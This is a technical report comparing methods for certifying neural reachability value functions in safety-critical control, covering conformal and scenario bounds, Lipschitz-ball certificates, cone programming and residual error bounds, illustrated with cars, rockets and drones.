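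Lin and Bansal use the case with one unknown to prove that split conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimization. In conformal prediction, the user picks an average error rate $\alpha$, which sets the number of scores to discard, $k=\lfloor (N+1)\alpha-1\rfloor$. In the parcel example, $\alpha=0.05$ and $N=99$ give $k=4$. With those four scores removed, the scenario program returns the conformal threshold, and its binomial bound is the tail of the Beta distribution. The proof is sound because $\alpha$ fixes $k$ before anyone looks at the data.

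In *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) also prove a result in the opposite direction. With a suitable score, the conformal guarantee becomes the classical scenario result that the average violation rate is at most $d/(N+1)$ when exactly $d$ samples determine the solution. Calafiore extends this to scenario programs that discard samples. A new case can violate the solution only if, once added to the sample, it would be discarded or help determine the solution. His general result bounds only the average violation rate, so it does not replace the binomial condition.

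The two methods can still give different sets because users usually ask them for different guarantees. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, applied both to an oscillator with 1,047 samples and a nominal error rate of 5%. The scenario method, at a confidence of $1-10^{-9}$, could discard six samples. Conformal prediction was set to an average error rate of 5%, which allows 51 discards (author's own arithmetic), and it produced a visibly smaller set. With 72,347 samples, the sets were almost identical.

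### Does the Beta statement hold for a counted $k$?

The Beta distribution applies when $k$ is fixed and the threshold $\hat q$ varies from sample to sample. Lin and Bansal instead fix the threshold at zero, where rollouts start to fail, so $k$ depends on the simulations. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that the discarding theorem requires $k$ to be chosen in advance, so Lin and Bansal's scenario proof has the same problem as their conformal one.

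The set $S$ is fixed, so its safe share is a single number, and the claim that this share follows a Beta distribution is false if read literally. A second sample of 3,684,118 states from the same set would probably give a number of failures other than 731, and therefore a different Beta distribution. A Bayesian could treat the distribution as a degree of belief about the safe share, but that requires a prior, and the prior that yields exactly $\text{Beta}(N-k,k+1)$ gives extra weight to very unsafe sets (author's own derivation).

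Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, go further and argue that this use of conformal prediction gives no valid safety guarantee. They illustrate the problem with two sampled states, each scored as safe or unsafe, and $k=1$ fixed in advance. The conformal theorem then gives, for example, 81% confidence that the prediction covers at least 10% of new states.

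Suppose that 95% of the states are unsafe. If both samples fail, the method predicts "safe or unsafe", which is always right but uninformative. Otherwise it predicts "safe", which is right for only 5% of new states. Both samples fail with probability 0.9025, so the method meets its 81% guarantee through uninformative predictions. Someone who sees one failure and one success would be wrong to conclude that at most 90% of the states are unsafe.

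The example refutes the derivation but not the resulting bound. For one failure in two samples, the Clopper–Pearson bound at 81% confidence is also 90%. It is wrong in this case too, as any confidence bound sometimes is, but its guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole, across all possible failure counts. Here the procedure errs whenever at least one sample passes, which happens 9.75% of the time, within the permitted 19% (author's own arithmetic). Coppola and Mazo themselves recommend such binomial intervals for certifying safety. Lin and Bansal's condition is identical to the Clopper–Pearson bound, so their reported safety levels remain valid for any set fixed before sampling.

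Dietrich and colleagues agree that a $k$ counted from the samples cannot set the conformal error rate. They show that the conformal bound can be repaired by making it hold for all $N+1$ possible counts at once, which means replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/(N+1)$. In their oscillator experiment, this raised the average bound from 0.0226 to 0.0280 with 1,500 test samples, and from 0.0073 to 0.0084 with 15,000. For Lin and Bansal's 731 failures at $\beta=10^{-16}$, the bound would rise from $2.65\times10^{-4}$ to about $2.80\times10^{-4}$ (this report's calculation). The repair is unnecessary because the plain binomial bound is already valid.

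There is also little room for a sharper bound. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, describe the binomial bound as virtually tight for a fixed set. Using 3,000 samples of a chaotic oscillator, they compared it with "wait-and-judge", a scenario method that needs no separate test data but must refit the set after removing each sample in turn. Fitting the set on half the samples and testing it on the other half gave $\varepsilon=0.018$ in under 15 seconds, while wait-and-judge gave 0.035 in about 22 minutes. These sets came from simulated trajectories and involved no neural value function, but the binomial bound applies to any set.

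### Retraining on simulated costs

If the statistics are nearly as sharp as they can be, a larger certified set requires a better ranking of the states. The learned value $\tilde V$ ranks states by how safe they would be under perfect control, but the test depends on the rollout cost $J_{\tilde\pi}$, which measures what happens under the induced policy. Ranking states by $J_{\tilde\pi}$ would be ideal, since it is positive for exactly the states whose rollouts succeed.

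Lin and Bansal approximate this ranking by training a network to predict the rollout cost, as they did for binning. They call this *outlier-adjusted* verification:

1. Simulate the induced policy from random states and record each cost $J_{\tilde\pi}(x_i,0)$.
2. Retrain the value network to match these costs by least squares. An optimistic error, where the prediction is higher than the true cost, counts 1,000 times as much as a conservative one.
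3. During retraining, save several versions of the network. On separate validation states, find the highest prediction that each version gives to a failing state, and keep the version for which this number is lowest.
4. Draw new samples and certify a level set of the retrained network with the binomial condition.

The original policy still steers the vehicle, and the retrained network only determines which starting states to accept. Step 3 uses the correction level from the earlier algorithm as a benchmark. As with binning, a badly trained network would reduce the volume of accepted states without compromising safety.

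Lin and Bansal tested the method on three problems, all with $\varepsilon\le10^{-4}$ and $\beta=10^{-16}$. As a baseline, they applied the same failure-tolerant test to the original network.

| Problem | State variables | Volume before retraining | Volume after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three cars, avoid | 9 | 0.782 | 0.80 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

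For the three cars, the gain is only 2.3%, and the largest visible change is where the third car is between the other two. Accepting failures matters much more in this case. If both experiments use the same network, relaxing $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ had already raised the volume from 0.56 to 0.782.

The rocket gains 9.6%, mostly in one corner of the state space. Trajectories that start there drop below the region the network was trained on, so its values are unreliable. The network still ranked nearby states correctly, which was enough for the induced policy to steer well, and the simulated costs showed that many rejected states were safe.

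In the third problem, the rocket must also avoid a tall obstacle beside the landing zone and stay above the zone's altitude. No level of the original network reached $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, although many starting states were safe. The network gave some failing states values as high as those of the safest states, so raising the level removed safe and unsafe states together. Retraining separated the two groups well enough to certify a volume of 0.19.

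None of these figures measures how much safe volume the certified set leaves out. Retraining cannot improve the policy, so apart from the small permitted share of failures, the certified set cannot be larger than the set of states whose rollouts succeed. Rollouts from random states across the whole domain would estimate the size of that set, even in nine dimensions.

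## How can a Lipschitz bound certify every state in a region?

Even a set with a tiny violation rate may contain unsafe states. *Certifiable Deep Learning for Reachability Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves safety for every state in a small ball using one simulation and a bound on how far apart two trajectories can drift.

Their method is for *reach-avoid* problems, in which a vehicle has to enter a target set and obey some constraints until it gets there. Let $h(x)$ be a function that is positive exactly inside the target set, and $c(x)$ one that is positive exactly where the constraints hold. Time advances in steps,

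$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t),$$

so $f$ now gives the next state instead of a rate of change. The disturbance $d_t$ has size at most $d_{\max}$. The *reach-avoid set* contains every state from which some controller succeeds against all allowed disturbances.

### One simulation and a bound on drift

Running the learned policy for $T$ steps from a state $\bar x_0$, with no disturbance, produces a *nominal trajectory* $\bar x_0, \bar x_1, \dots, \bar x_T$ and controls $\bar u_0, \dots, \bar u_{T-1}$.

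Now start somewhere else within distance $r$ of $\bar x_0$, apply the same list of controls and let the disturbance do whatever it likes. Call the resulting states $\tilde x_t$. Suppose that, for any fixed control, $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L_x$ with respect to the state and $L_d$ with respect to the disturbance. Both trajectories use the same control at each step, so their separation obeys

$$\|\tilde x_{t+1} - \bar x_{t+1}\| \;\le\; L_x\,\|\tilde x_t - \bar x_t\| + L_d\, d_{\max}.$$

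The separation starts at no more than $r$. After one step it is at most $L_x r + L_d d_{\max}$. The second step multiplies all of that by $L_x$ and adds another $L_d d_{\max}$. By induction, the separation after $t$ steps is at most

$$\Delta_t = L_x^t\, r + \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} L_x^\tau L_d\, d_{\max}.$$

If $h$ and $c$ have Lipschitz constants $L_h$ and $L_c$, then at step $t$ every trajectory from the ball satisfies

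$$h(\tilde x_t) \ge h(\bar x_t) - L_h\Delta_t, \qquad c(\tilde x_t) \ge c(\bar x_t) - L_c\Delta_t .$$

The ball passes if, at some step, the first lower bound is positive and the second has been positive at every step up to and including that one. All the trajectories are then inside the target set at that step, and none has violated a constraint up to that point.

Here is an invented example with $r = 0.1$, $L_x = 1.1$, $L_h = L_c = 1$ and no disturbance:

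| Step | $\Delta_t$ | Nominal $c$ | Lower bound on $c$ | Nominal $h$ | Lower bound on $h$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.400 | −0.80 | −0.900 |
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.30 | 0.190 | −0.50 | −0.610 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.14 | 0.019 | −0.20 | −0.321 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.25 | 0.117 | 0.10 | −0.033 |
| 4 | 0.146 | 0.40 | 0.254 | 0.20 | 0.054 |

The nominal trajectory reaches the target at step 3, but some nearby trajectories may still be just outside. By step 4 they are all inside, so the ball is certified. The margin is smallest at step 2, where the nominal trajectory passes close to an obstacle. With $r = 0.12$, $\Delta_2$ would be 0.145, which exceeds the margin of 0.14, so the ball would not be certified. Every state in it might still be safe, but this calculation couldn't prove it.

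One can also solve for the radius $r$. In the example, the constraint at step 2 allows $r$ up to $0.14/1.1^2 \approx 0.116$, and it gives no smaller limit at any other step up to the fourth. *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) also divides a margin by a Lipschitz constant, to find the radius of balls around the training trajectories of a different kind of learned controller. These balls give a guarantee for only one step ahead, and the paper calls the radius conservative because a single constant has to cover the most sensitive part of the state space.

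### Why the controls are replayed

If the policy instead reacted to each trajectory separately, the next state would be $f(x, \pi(x), d)$, where $\pi$ is the learned policy. The Lipschitz constant of this map with respect to $x$ could be as large as $L_x + L_u L_\pi$, where $L_u$ measures how strongly the control affects the next state and $L_\pi$ measures how sharply the control changes with the current state.

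For many safety controllers, the Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$ is infinite. The Dubins car's optimal steering jumps from full left to full right where the car points straight at the disc, so two cars that start a millimetre apart can separate quickly. Both are safe, but no Lipschitz argument about the closed loop can use one car's safety to certify the other's.

If two cars start close together and replay the same recorded left turn, they stay close together. The bound depends only on the constants of the vehicle model, which an engineer can usually work out by hand, so the policy can be a network of any size or shape. Bounding a network's own output is a separate and harder problem. The proof is valid because it only has to show that one way of steering works, as with a single successful rollout.

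The guarantee therefore applies to the recorded controls, which Li and colleagues call the certified control inputs. A vehicle that starts elsewhere in the ball and runs the policy from its own state may choose different controls, which the proof doesn't cover.

### How fast the ball grows

If $L_x$ is above 1, the factor $L_x^t$ grows exponentially with $t$. The table below, calculated for this report, starts from $r = 0.1$ and uses the paper's experimental horizons of 15 and 30 steps. The last column adds a disturbance that contributes $L_d d_{\max} = 0.01$ at each step.

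| $L_x$ | $\Delta_{15}$, no disturbance | $\Delta_{30}$, no disturbance | $\Delta_{15}$, with disturbance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.02 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 1.1 | 0.42 | 1.7 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 44 | 19,000 | 53 |

If distances are in metres, the bottom row is useless for any ordinary obstacle course. At 1.02, the small repeated disturbance adds more to the bound than the size of the ball does.

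Shorter time steps don't help much. They bring $L_x$ closer to 1 but increase the number of steps in the same proportion, so the growth over one second stays about the same.

The Dubins car is an easy case. With steps of 0.1 s, its $L_x$ is about 1.030, measuring position in metres and heading in radians, so the radius grows by a factor of 1.35 over ten steps. The car that points at the disc from 0.7 m away has 0.092 m of clearance, which certifies every starting state within $r = 0.068$ of it. These states include cars with the same heading up to 6.8 cm away, and cars in the same position pointing up to 3.9° to either side (author's own arithmetic). Straight ahead, the real boundary of the safe set is about 12 cm away. The certified radius is smaller because every state within it must be safe, including those reached by the worst combination of a shift and a turn.

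Over one second, the bound is nearly exact: the true worst-case growth is a factor of 1.34. Over ten seconds, the bound gives a factor of 20, while the true factor is 6.2 (author's own arithmetic). The heading error of a replayed trajectory stays constant, so its position error grows linearly, but the Lipschitz bound compounds at every step as if the error pointed in the worst direction each time.

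### What a common arrival time costs

Even a perfect drift bound would miss some safe states, as a small example from the paper shows. Li and colleagues use the system

$$x_{t+1} = 1.01\,x_t + 0.01\,(u_t + d_t), \qquad |u_t|\le 1,\quad |d_t| \le 0.5,$$

where the state has to get below −1 without first going below −2. The reach-avoid set is the interval from −2 to 0.5. At 0.5, full control to the left and full disturbance to the right leave the state exactly where it is.

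If the state starts at 0 and the control pushes left at every step, the least helpful disturbance keeps the state from getting below −1 until step 111. With the most helpful disturbance, the state gets there much sooner and is past −2 by step 86. Each of these trajectories enters the target at some point with no earlier violation, but the certificate requires a single step at which all of them are in the target with no earlier violation. No such step exists, so the certificate fails even for a ball of radius zero.

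The same thing happens for every starting state from −0.25 upwards, whatever policy supplies the controls. These states make up 30% of the reach-avoid set (author's own derivation). A controller that observed the state could stop on arrival, but the replayed list of controls is fixed and can't adjust to a favourable disturbance.

### A tighter bound from cone programming

The quantity $\Delta_t$ is a single number, so it describes a ball in all the state variables together and doesn't capture the direction of the errors. In the drone experiment, for instance, the disturbance can't move the overtaking drone because it affects only the other drone's acceleration, but the ball still expands in the overtaking drone's coordinates.

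A rough calculation illustrates the loss. It assumes, for simplicity, that a step lasts 0.1 s and that both drones are points whose acceleration is the control. The published disturbance limit is 0.1 m/s². Starting from $r = 0.1$, the Lipschitz bound after 15 steps is 0.43. The overtaking drone has to be within 0.3 m of the gate's centre line, so the ball would fail there even if the nominal flight went exactly through the middle. The drone's sideways error can't actually exceed 0.18 m, which leaves 0.12 m to spare (author's own arithmetic).

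The second certificate in the paper keeps track of directions by means of *second-order cone programming*. This is a kind of convex optimization in which the constraints are linear inequalities and limits on the length of a vector. Convexity means that a solver can find the true minimum and not just a local one. The unknowns are the starting state, the disturbance at each step and all the later states. The constraints are:

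- the starting state lies within $r$ of $\bar x_0$;
- every disturbance has length at most $d_{\max}$;
- each state follows from the previous one under the replayed control, within linear upper and lower bounds on $f$.

The third item is exact when the dynamics are linear. For nonlinear dynamics, the linear bounds come from a Taylor series, and the resulting set is somewhat larger than the true reachable set.

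For each step, the solver then finds the worst case by minimising each function that defines the target or a constraint. If all the minima are positive, every admissible trajectory is inside the target and satisfies the constraints at that step. This works even for collision avoidance, where the allowed region (everything outside a disc) isn't convex. The squared distance to the disc's centre is a convex function of position, so its minimum over a convex set of states is easy to find.

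The drone problem requires 12 programs per step, or 180 over 15 steps (author's own count). Six are for the functions that define the target set, five are for the constraint functions, and one finds the largest possible height difference between the drones, which one of the constraints needs. The Lipschitz certificate is faster because it needs one simulation and some subtractions. The sequence $\Delta_t$ is the same for every starting state, so it can be computed in advance.

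Li and colleagues claim only that the cone version can be less conservative. It is guaranteed to be less conservative if its set of possible states fits inside the Lipschitz ball at every step and flat faces and quadratic functions describe the target and the constraints exactly. It doesn't help in the one-variable example, because the drift bound is already exact there.

The time to evaluate either certificate once grows only polynomially with the number of state variables and the length of the horizon. But the number of balls needed to cover a whole region grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

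### The discounted value function

To obtain a policy in the first place, Li and colleagues train networks by reinforcement learning on a new value function,

$$V_\gamma(x) = \max_{\pi}\min_{\phi}\,\sup_{t}\;\min\Big\{\gamma^t h(x_t),\; \min_{\tau\le t}\gamma^\tau c(x_\tau)\Big\},$$

where $\phi$ is the disturbance's policy and the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The expression in braces is positive if the trajectory is in the target at step $t$ and has obeyed the constraints so far. Multiplying by powers of $\gamma$ can't change a sign, so for any $\gamma$ the states with $V_\gamma > 0$ are exactly the reach-avoid set.

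Without the discount, the value can jump, and networks fit jumps badly. In the one-variable example, a state just below 0.5 eventually drifts through the middle of the target and has a value of almost 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the disturbance can hold the state in place forever, and the value is −1.5 (author's own arithmetic). With the discount, the state just below 0.5 reaches the target so late that its value is close to zero, and the value at 0.5 is zero, so the jump disappears.

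The general condition is $\gamma L_f < 1$, where $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in the state (the same as $L_x$). Two states that start a distance $s$ apart are at most $L_f^t s$ apart after $t$ steps under the same controls and disturbances. Their values of $h$ or $c$ then differ by at most $L L_f^t s$, where $L$ is the larger of $L_h$ and $L_c$. Discounting multiplies this bound by $\gamma^t$, and the result, $(\gamma L_f)^t L s$, is at most $L s$ when $\gamma L_f < 1$. So $V_\gamma$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. In the example, $L_f = 1.01$, so any $\gamma$ below about 0.990 satisfies the condition.

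*Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced a Lipschitz continuous reach-avoid value. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) gives a continuous-time version that discounts by $e^{-\gamma t}$, so a larger $\gamma$ now means a stronger discount, and the condition becomes $L_f < \gamma$.

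Discounting also gives the training target a unique solution, because the update rule for $V_\gamma$ multiplies the largest difference between any two candidate functions by at most $\gamma$. Earlier methods for the undiscounted value had to approximate the rule and move $\gamma$ gradually towards 1. But a heavy discount can make the learned set leave out states that take many steps to succeed. With $\gamma = 0.95$, success after 100 steps counts for only 0.6% of its undiscounted value (author's own arithmetic), and a small network error can make that value negative. If $\gamma$ is too close to 1, training becomes unstable. The paper uses 0.95 in both of its experiments.

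None of this affects the certificates' validity. They use the learned policy to generate one list of controls and don't use the learned values, so a ball that passed would still be safe even if those values were wrong everywhere. A bad policy only reduces the number of balls that pass.

### Drones and a highway

In the first experiment, two small drones race for a gate of radius 0.3 m. The state has 12 variables, three for position and three for velocity per drone. The overtaking drone must be ahead of its rival, faster, and lined up with the gate. When it is below the rival, it must also stay out of the rival's downwash, a zone with a radius of about 0.45 m at the rival's height that widens further down. The rival's acceleration is uncertain by up to 0.1 m/s².

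The second experiment is a simulated highway with ten state variables, where a car overtakes another while a third vehicle approaches from the opposite direction. Li and colleagues drew starting states from three different regions and ran the learned policy against random disturbances. The success rates were:

| Starting states drawn from | Drone racing | Highway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large region of the state space | 0.766 | 0.878 |
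| The learned reach-avoid set | 0.889 | 0.992 |
| The cone-certified set | 1.0 | 1.0 |

One in nine starts that the drone network marked as safe ended in failure, so the learned set could not be trusted by itself. The perfect scores in the last row match the theory, but they are a weaker test than they look because random disturbances are seldom the worst ones. The runs also used the policy itself, which reacts to the state, while the proof is about replayed controls.

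Other controllers did worse from the same certified states. On the highway, three reinforcement-learning baselines succeeded in 89% to 95% of runs from these states, and each succeeded slightly less often than it did from the learned set. Certification guarantees only that a particular list of controls works from a state, so it doesn't cover a vehicle that uses different controls.

The paper plots the volumes of the learned, cone-certified and Lipschitz-certified sets for several values of $\gamma$, each estimated from 10,000 random states, but doesn't give the numbers. The success rates give a rough upper bound on how much of the learned set is certified. For the drones, if all starts in the certified set succeed and 11% of those in the learned set fail, the certified part can't be much more than 89% of the learned set (author's own arithmetic). The success rates give no lower bound, and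 there is no true solution in 12 dimensions to compare with.

The paper reports that $\gamma = 0.95$ makes $V_\gamma$ Lipschitz continuous in both problems, which hints at why the Lipschitz version works here. If this continuity rests on the condition $\gamma L_f < 1$, then $L_f$ is below 1.053. Without disturbances, a ball of radius 0.1 would then grow to at most 0.22 over the drones' 15 steps and 0.47 over the highway's 30 (this report's calculation), which puts both systems near the slow-growth end of the growth table.

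Both certificates ran at 10 Hz or faster for balls of radius 0.1, which is fast enough to use during a flight. Certifying a ball also covers errors in state estimation, as long as the drone's true state is within $r$ of the estimated one. The paper suggests building the check into a *safety filter*. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* lists two parts for such a filter, a monitor that checks proposed actions and a fallback. A passing certificate could supply both, with its sign serving as the monitor and its recorded controls as the fallback.

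Li and colleagues also flew the race with real Crazyflie drones. In the flights they illustrate, the overtaking drone starts 10 cm behind its rival and half a metre to the side. It flies at 0.7 m/s to the rival's 0.3 m/s and passes safely. Such flights mainly test whether the mathematical model resembles the drone, which the proof assumes.

### Loosening the bound

Choi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) list "conservative by design" among the method's limitations in *Certified Learning of Safety Certificates*, a set of slides from the same Berkeley group. They also warn that a policy learned offline may meet conditions it wasn't trained for. Two papers from 2026 keep the replayed controls and the safety margins but replace the Lipschitz drift bound.

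*From Global to Local* measures the drift instead of bounding it. It draws random pairs of nearby starting states, replays the first state's controls from the second, and records the largest separation at each step. Scenario optimization then limits how often a new pair will exceed that separation. The measured drift can be far smaller than $\Delta_t$ when the worst direction is rare, but the guarantee covers most pairs of states rather than every state in a ball. The paper's model also leaves out disturbances.

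Its theorem also seems to need a small correction. The scenario bound holds for each step separately, with a violation rate of $\varepsilon$, but a trajectory is safe only if the drift stays within bounds at every step. Over 15 steps, the rates could add up to $15\varepsilon$. Treating the 15 separations as 15 unknowns in one scenario program would bring the rate for the whole trajectory back to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = \beta = 10^{-3}$, this raises the required sample size from about 15,800 to about 43,800 (author's own derivation).

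Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, exploit the structure of one vehicle. Their robot is a unicycle model, like the Dubins car but with adjustable speed. Suppose a disturbance can push its position at up to $\bar d$ metres per second and its heading at up to $\bar d_\theta$ radians per second. After time $t$ the heading error is at most $\bar d_\theta t$. An error of that size makes the position error grow at no more than $v_{\max}\bar d_\theta t$, on top of the direct push $\bar d$. Integrating gives

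$$\text{position error} \;\le\; \bar d\,t + \tfrac12 v_{\max}\bar d_\theta t^2 .$$

This bound grows with the square of time, while the general Lipschitz bound grows exponentially. For a vehicle at 0.6 m/s with $\bar d = 0.01$ and $\bar d_\theta = 0.01$, this bound is 0.4 m after ten seconds and the general one is about 0.9 m. After twenty seconds, they are 1.4 m and 19 m (author's own arithmetic).

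Muenprasitivej and Aksaray use their bound only for the disturbance. They subtract it from each simulated trajectory's safety margin, then use a binomial test on random samples to cover the starting states. A trajectory that passes is safe against every allowed disturbance, but the starting states between the samples have only a statistical guarantee. The better bound also has a drawback, since someone has to derive it separately for each type of vehicle.

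## Can the learned value function itself be bounded everywhere?

Certified balls come from simulated trajectories and don't use the learned values. Another deterministic method bounds the error of the learned values. If $\tilde V$ is never more than 0.1 above $V$, then every state with $\tilde V > 0.1$ is safe, and no simulation is needed. $V$ is unknown in high dimensions, so the error has to be bounded indirectly through the residual, which can be computed from the network and the dynamics alone.

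### From the residual to the error

Solanki and colleagues write the reachability equation as

$$D_tV + \min\{0, H\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x).$$

This has the same solution as the variational inequality in the first section. The zero inside the minimum keeps $V$ from rising when the car has more time left, since extra time can only bring it closer to the disc. Suppose that at every state in the domain and every time,

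$$|\tilde V(x,T) - l(x)| \le \eta_1, \qquad \big|D_t\tilde V + \min\{0,\tilde H\}\big| \le \eta_2 .$$

Then

$$|\tilde V(x,t) - V(x,t)| \;\le\; \eta_1 + \eta_2\,(T-t).$$

The residual is an error per second, so it accumulates over the remaining time. The error bound at the start is $E = \eta_1 + \eta_2 T$. States with $\tilde V > E$ are safe, states with $\tilde V \le -E$ are inside the tube, and the states in between are undecided. $E$ is used like the correction level $\delta$, but it holds for every state.

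For safety, only one half of the bound matters: $\tilde V$ must not exceed $V$ by more than $E$. A short argument proves this half (author's own derivation). Let the car follow the induced policy from $x$ at time $t$. The policy picks the control that attains $\tilde H$, so the learned value along the trajectory changes at the rate $D_t\tilde V + \tilde H$, which is at least $-\eta_2$. By time $\tau$ it has dropped by at most $\eta_2(\tau-t)$. Now freeze the car where it is and let only the clock run on to $T$. $D_t\tilde V$ is also at least $-\eta_2$, so the learned value drops by at most another $\eta_2(T-\tau)$. At time $T$ it is within $\eta_1$ of $l$. Therefore

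$$l(x(\tau)) \;\ge\; \tilde V(x,t) - \eta_2(\tau-t) - \eta_2(T-\tau) - \eta_1 .$$

The two middle terms add up to $\eta_2(T-t)$ for any $\tau$, so the rollout cost $J_{\tilde\pi}$ is at least $\tilde V - \eta_1 - \eta_2(T-t)$. Since $V$ is never smaller than $J_{\tilde\pi}$, it has the same lower bound. The argument also shows that the induced policy itself keeps the car safe, provided it can update its steering continuously, whereas a certified ball guarantees safety only under a recorded list of controls.

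Solanki and colleagues prove both halves, with a disturbance included. They define two auxiliary problems that add or subtract a term of $\eta_2$ per second, so their values differ from $V$ by at most $\eta_2(T-t)$. They then show that $\tilde V$ lies between these two values using the *comparison principle*, which says that if one function has a residual at least as high as another's everywhere and its values at the final time are no higher, it cannot lie above the other at any earlier time.

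### The conditions

The theorem assumes that the dynamics and $l$ are bounded and Lipschitz continuous. The network must be differentiable, as a sine network is, but $V$ need not be differentiable everywhere. Hofgard's convergence result required a smooth $V$.

The bound on the residual must hold wherever the trajectory goes. If the certified domain is a box and the car drives out of it, the argument above no longer applies. For a Dubins car with a one-second horizon, the box must therefore extend 0.6 m beyond the positions of interest on every side (author's own arithmetic).

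The size of the level shift also depends on the form of the equation. DeepReach's loss uses $\min\{D_t\tilde V + \tilde H,\ l - \tilde V\}$, and a bound of $\eta_2$ on that expression allows $\tilde V$ to exceed $l$ by $\eta_2$. Givens and colleagues therefore shift DeepReach's level by $\eta_2(T+1)$, which is twice as much when $T = 1$. The terminal error $\eta_1$ is easier to deal with, because writing the learned value as $l(x) + (T-t)N(x,t)$, where $N$ is the network's output, makes it exactly zero.

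### Why an accurate network can have a large residual

A small residual everywhere guarantees a small error, but the converse is false, as the Dubins car's crease shows (author's own derivation). When the car points straight at the disc from 0.7 m away, driving forward lowers the value at 0.47 m per second. Turning either way raises the value at the same rate, because the value has a slope of 0.43 m per radian and the car turns at 1.1 radians per second. The two effects cancel, as the equation requires.

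A sine network can't reproduce the crease exactly, so it rounds the crease off. Somewhere in the rounded strip, the slope with respect to heading passes through zero, so turning appears to have no benefit there and the residual is about −0.47. Making the strip narrower improves the learned value but leaves this residual unchanged. With $T=1$, a worst-case certificate has to shift the level by at least 0.47 m, which is more than the 0.37 m that Lin and Bansal's sampling method needed for their deliberately undertrained network.

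The actual error near the crease can be tiny because a car that starts to turn leaves the strip almost at once, but the bound applies the worst residual over the whole second.

A one-sided certificate can avoid this problem. Givens and colleagues prove that bounding the residual on the optimistic side is enough to guarantee that the true tube lies inside the shifted learned tube. A network could then learn a lower function without the crease, such as the value of always turning left. That function would classify as unsafe every state from which only a right turn is safe.

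Givens and colleagues apply this result to networks with up to 13 state variables, but with sampled residuals. From 200,000 random points, they computed a level that covers 99% of the domain with 99.9% confidence:

| Problem | State variables | DeepReach | ConDR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two aircraft, relative coordinates | 3 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Two aircraft, absolute coordinates | 6 | 0.056 | 0.033 |
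| Three vehicles | 9 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 0.231 | 0.158 |

ConDR's levels are lower partly because its training pushes the residual past zero to the conservative side, by a margin of 0.02 in the first three problems and 0.085 in the last. With nine variables, the shifted tube fills 25% of the state space, compared with 38% for DeepReach. However, the residual can be any size in the remaining 1% of the domain, which could easily contain the strip around a crease.

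### Filling the gaps in a grid

To bound the residual at every point, one can evaluate it on a grid and use a Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps. Let $r$ be the residual, $L_r$ its Lipschitz constant, $h$ the grid spacing and $n$ the number of inputs, including time. No point is further than $h\sqrt n/2$ from a grid point, so

$$\max |r| \;\le\; \max_{\text{grid}} |r| + L_r\,\frac{h\sqrt n}{2}.$$

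The difficulty is finding $L_r$. The residual contains the network's slopes, so its rate of change depends on the network's second derivatives. If $M_1$ bounds the slopes, $M_2$ the second derivatives, $F$ the speed at which the state moves and $L_f$ the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, then

$$L_r \le \sqrt{1+F^2}\,M_2 + L_f M_1 .$$

For the Dubins car this is about $1.6\,M_2 + 0.6\,M_1$ (author's own derivation). A ReLU network has no finite $M_2$ because its slopes jump, but a sine network has one because, as *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) explains, its derivatives are also built from sine networks.

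The standard way to bound $M_1$ is to multiply the layers' own constants together. Layer $k$ multiplies its input by a matrix $W_k$, which stretches distances by at most its norm $\|W_k\|$, and then applies $\sin(\omega_0\,\cdot)$, whose slope is at most the frequency factor $\omega_0$. Writing $a_k = \omega_0\|W_k\|$, a network with three hidden layers has

$$M_1 \le a_1a_2a_3\,\|W_4\| .$$

*LoCA* (2026), a paper on neural encoders for geographic locations, still bounds its sine network in this way.

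Second derivatives grow faster. A layer curves its input because the sine is curved, and it also stretches the curvature it receives from the layer below. With $P_k = a_1\cdots a_k$ and $B_0 = 0$, the curvature after layer $k$ is at most

$$B_k \le P_k^2 + a_k B_{k-1}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_2 \le \|W_4\|\,B_3 .$$

The table applies these formulas to the Dubins car. The layer norms are assumed for illustration and don't come from a trained network. All three hidden layers have the same $a$, the last layer has norm 1, and the grid is fine enough for the gaps to add at most 0.1 to the residual bound (author's own arithmetic).

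| Assumed $a$ per layer | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $L_r$ | Grid points per unit volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5.4 | $9\times10^6$ |
| 2 | 8 | 112 | 184 | $1\times10^{13}$ |
| 3 | 27 | 1,053 | 1,700 | $8\times10^{16}$ |
| 5 | 125 | 19,375 | 31,000 | $9\times10^{21}$ |

For large $a$, the slope bound grows as $a^3$ and the second-derivative bound as $a^6$. Both bounds are usually far too high. At 0.7 m, the car's true value function has a slope of about 1.1, while the bound in the third row is 27. The product would be exact only if every layer stretched its input most in the direction the previous layer had stretched it. The second-derivative bound also assumes that each sine is at its steepest and most curved at once, which is impossible.

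Small errors in the constants also multiply across layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, corrects the sigmoid activation's constant from the 1 used in earlier literature to 1/4. Over three layers, this correction alone tightens the bound by a factor of 64 (author's own arithmetic).

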